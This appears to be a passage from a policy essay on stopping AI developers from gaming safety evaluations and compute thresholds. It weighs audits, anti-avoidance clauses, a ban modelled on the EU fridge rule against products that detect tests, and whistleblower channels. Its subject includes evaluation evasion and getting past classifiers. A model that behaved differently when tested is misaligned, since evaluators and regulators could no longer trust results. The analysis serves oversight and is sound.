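A tester could avoid being given a special variant by buying access anonymously. That works for checking safeguards, but measuring the underlying capability requires a version with the safeguards off, which only the developer can supply. The developer should therefore have to name the exact snapshot before testing starts. Singh and colleagues also want Chatbot Arena to publish every score permanently and to limit each provider to, for example, three private variants at once. LMArena plans a milder rule, under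 which a score will be marked as provisional until it has 2,000 new votes if the provider tests more than ten models in parallel before a release. For safety tests, publishing every result seems better, as long as the rules also require a minimum set of tests.

Random audits raise the chance of detection. If auditors check one release in five and catch half of the false reports they examine, a false report has a 10% chance of being caught. To exceed the 13% in the example, they would have to check more than 26% of releases. Auditors would also need skilled staff and access to confidential systems, and giving more people access creates more ways for weights to leak. They would sometimes wrongly accuse honest developers, so after a suspicious result they should run a second test before any fine.

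An anti-avoidance clause lets regulators ignore an arrangement if its main purpose is to escape a duty. They could, for instance, treat two specialist models behind one router as a single model. But purpose is hard to prove. If GPT-5 did take less compute than GPT-4.5, a regulator could have mistaken the reduction for avoidance.

Rules about conduct are easier to apply than rules about motives. The EU's 2019 ecodesign regulation for fridges bans products that detect when they are being tested and automatically change their performance to get a better result. A similar rule for AI could ban developers from submitting a model for testing that differs from the one on sale, unless they disclose the difference.

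In disputes like the one over GPT-5.3-Codex, a law could require the stricter reading of an ambiguous framework until the developer publishes a clearer version. Similarly, courts often interpret unclear contracts against the side that wrote them. But SB 53 lets developers choose most of their own promises, so stricter enforcement might lead them to promise less. A legal minimum would limit how far they could reduce those promises.

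Regulators could also commit to reviewing compute thresholds on a fixed schedule, which makes it harder for companies to block an update by lobbying. But AI developers could plan their training runs around a newly announced threshold, much as Japan's car manufacturers soon clustered at the new steps.

Smaller steps might help more. Regulators could require a short notice at 2 × 10²⁵ operations, a summary of tests at 5 × 10²⁵ and a full report at 10²⁶, so that a developer would gain little by staying below any one threshold. This would make the law more complicated and create paperwork for more companies.

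Whistleblower protection may be the easiest way to raise the chance of detection, because employees already know which tests the company ran and which results it left out. If protection raised that chance from 10% to 30%, the maximum expected fine in the example would rise from €60 million to €180 million, well above the gain. SB 53 protects employees whose work involves assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. It might not cover an engineer who prepares a special variant for a leaderboard, or an outside contractor.

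Whistleblowers can be mistaken, and a public leak could reveal how to get past a classifier. A confidential channel to a regulator with technical staff would reduce both problems. It could also bring information out sooner. LeCun, for example, made his remarks about Llama 4 only as he was leaving Meta, long after the results could have influenced anyone's choice of model.
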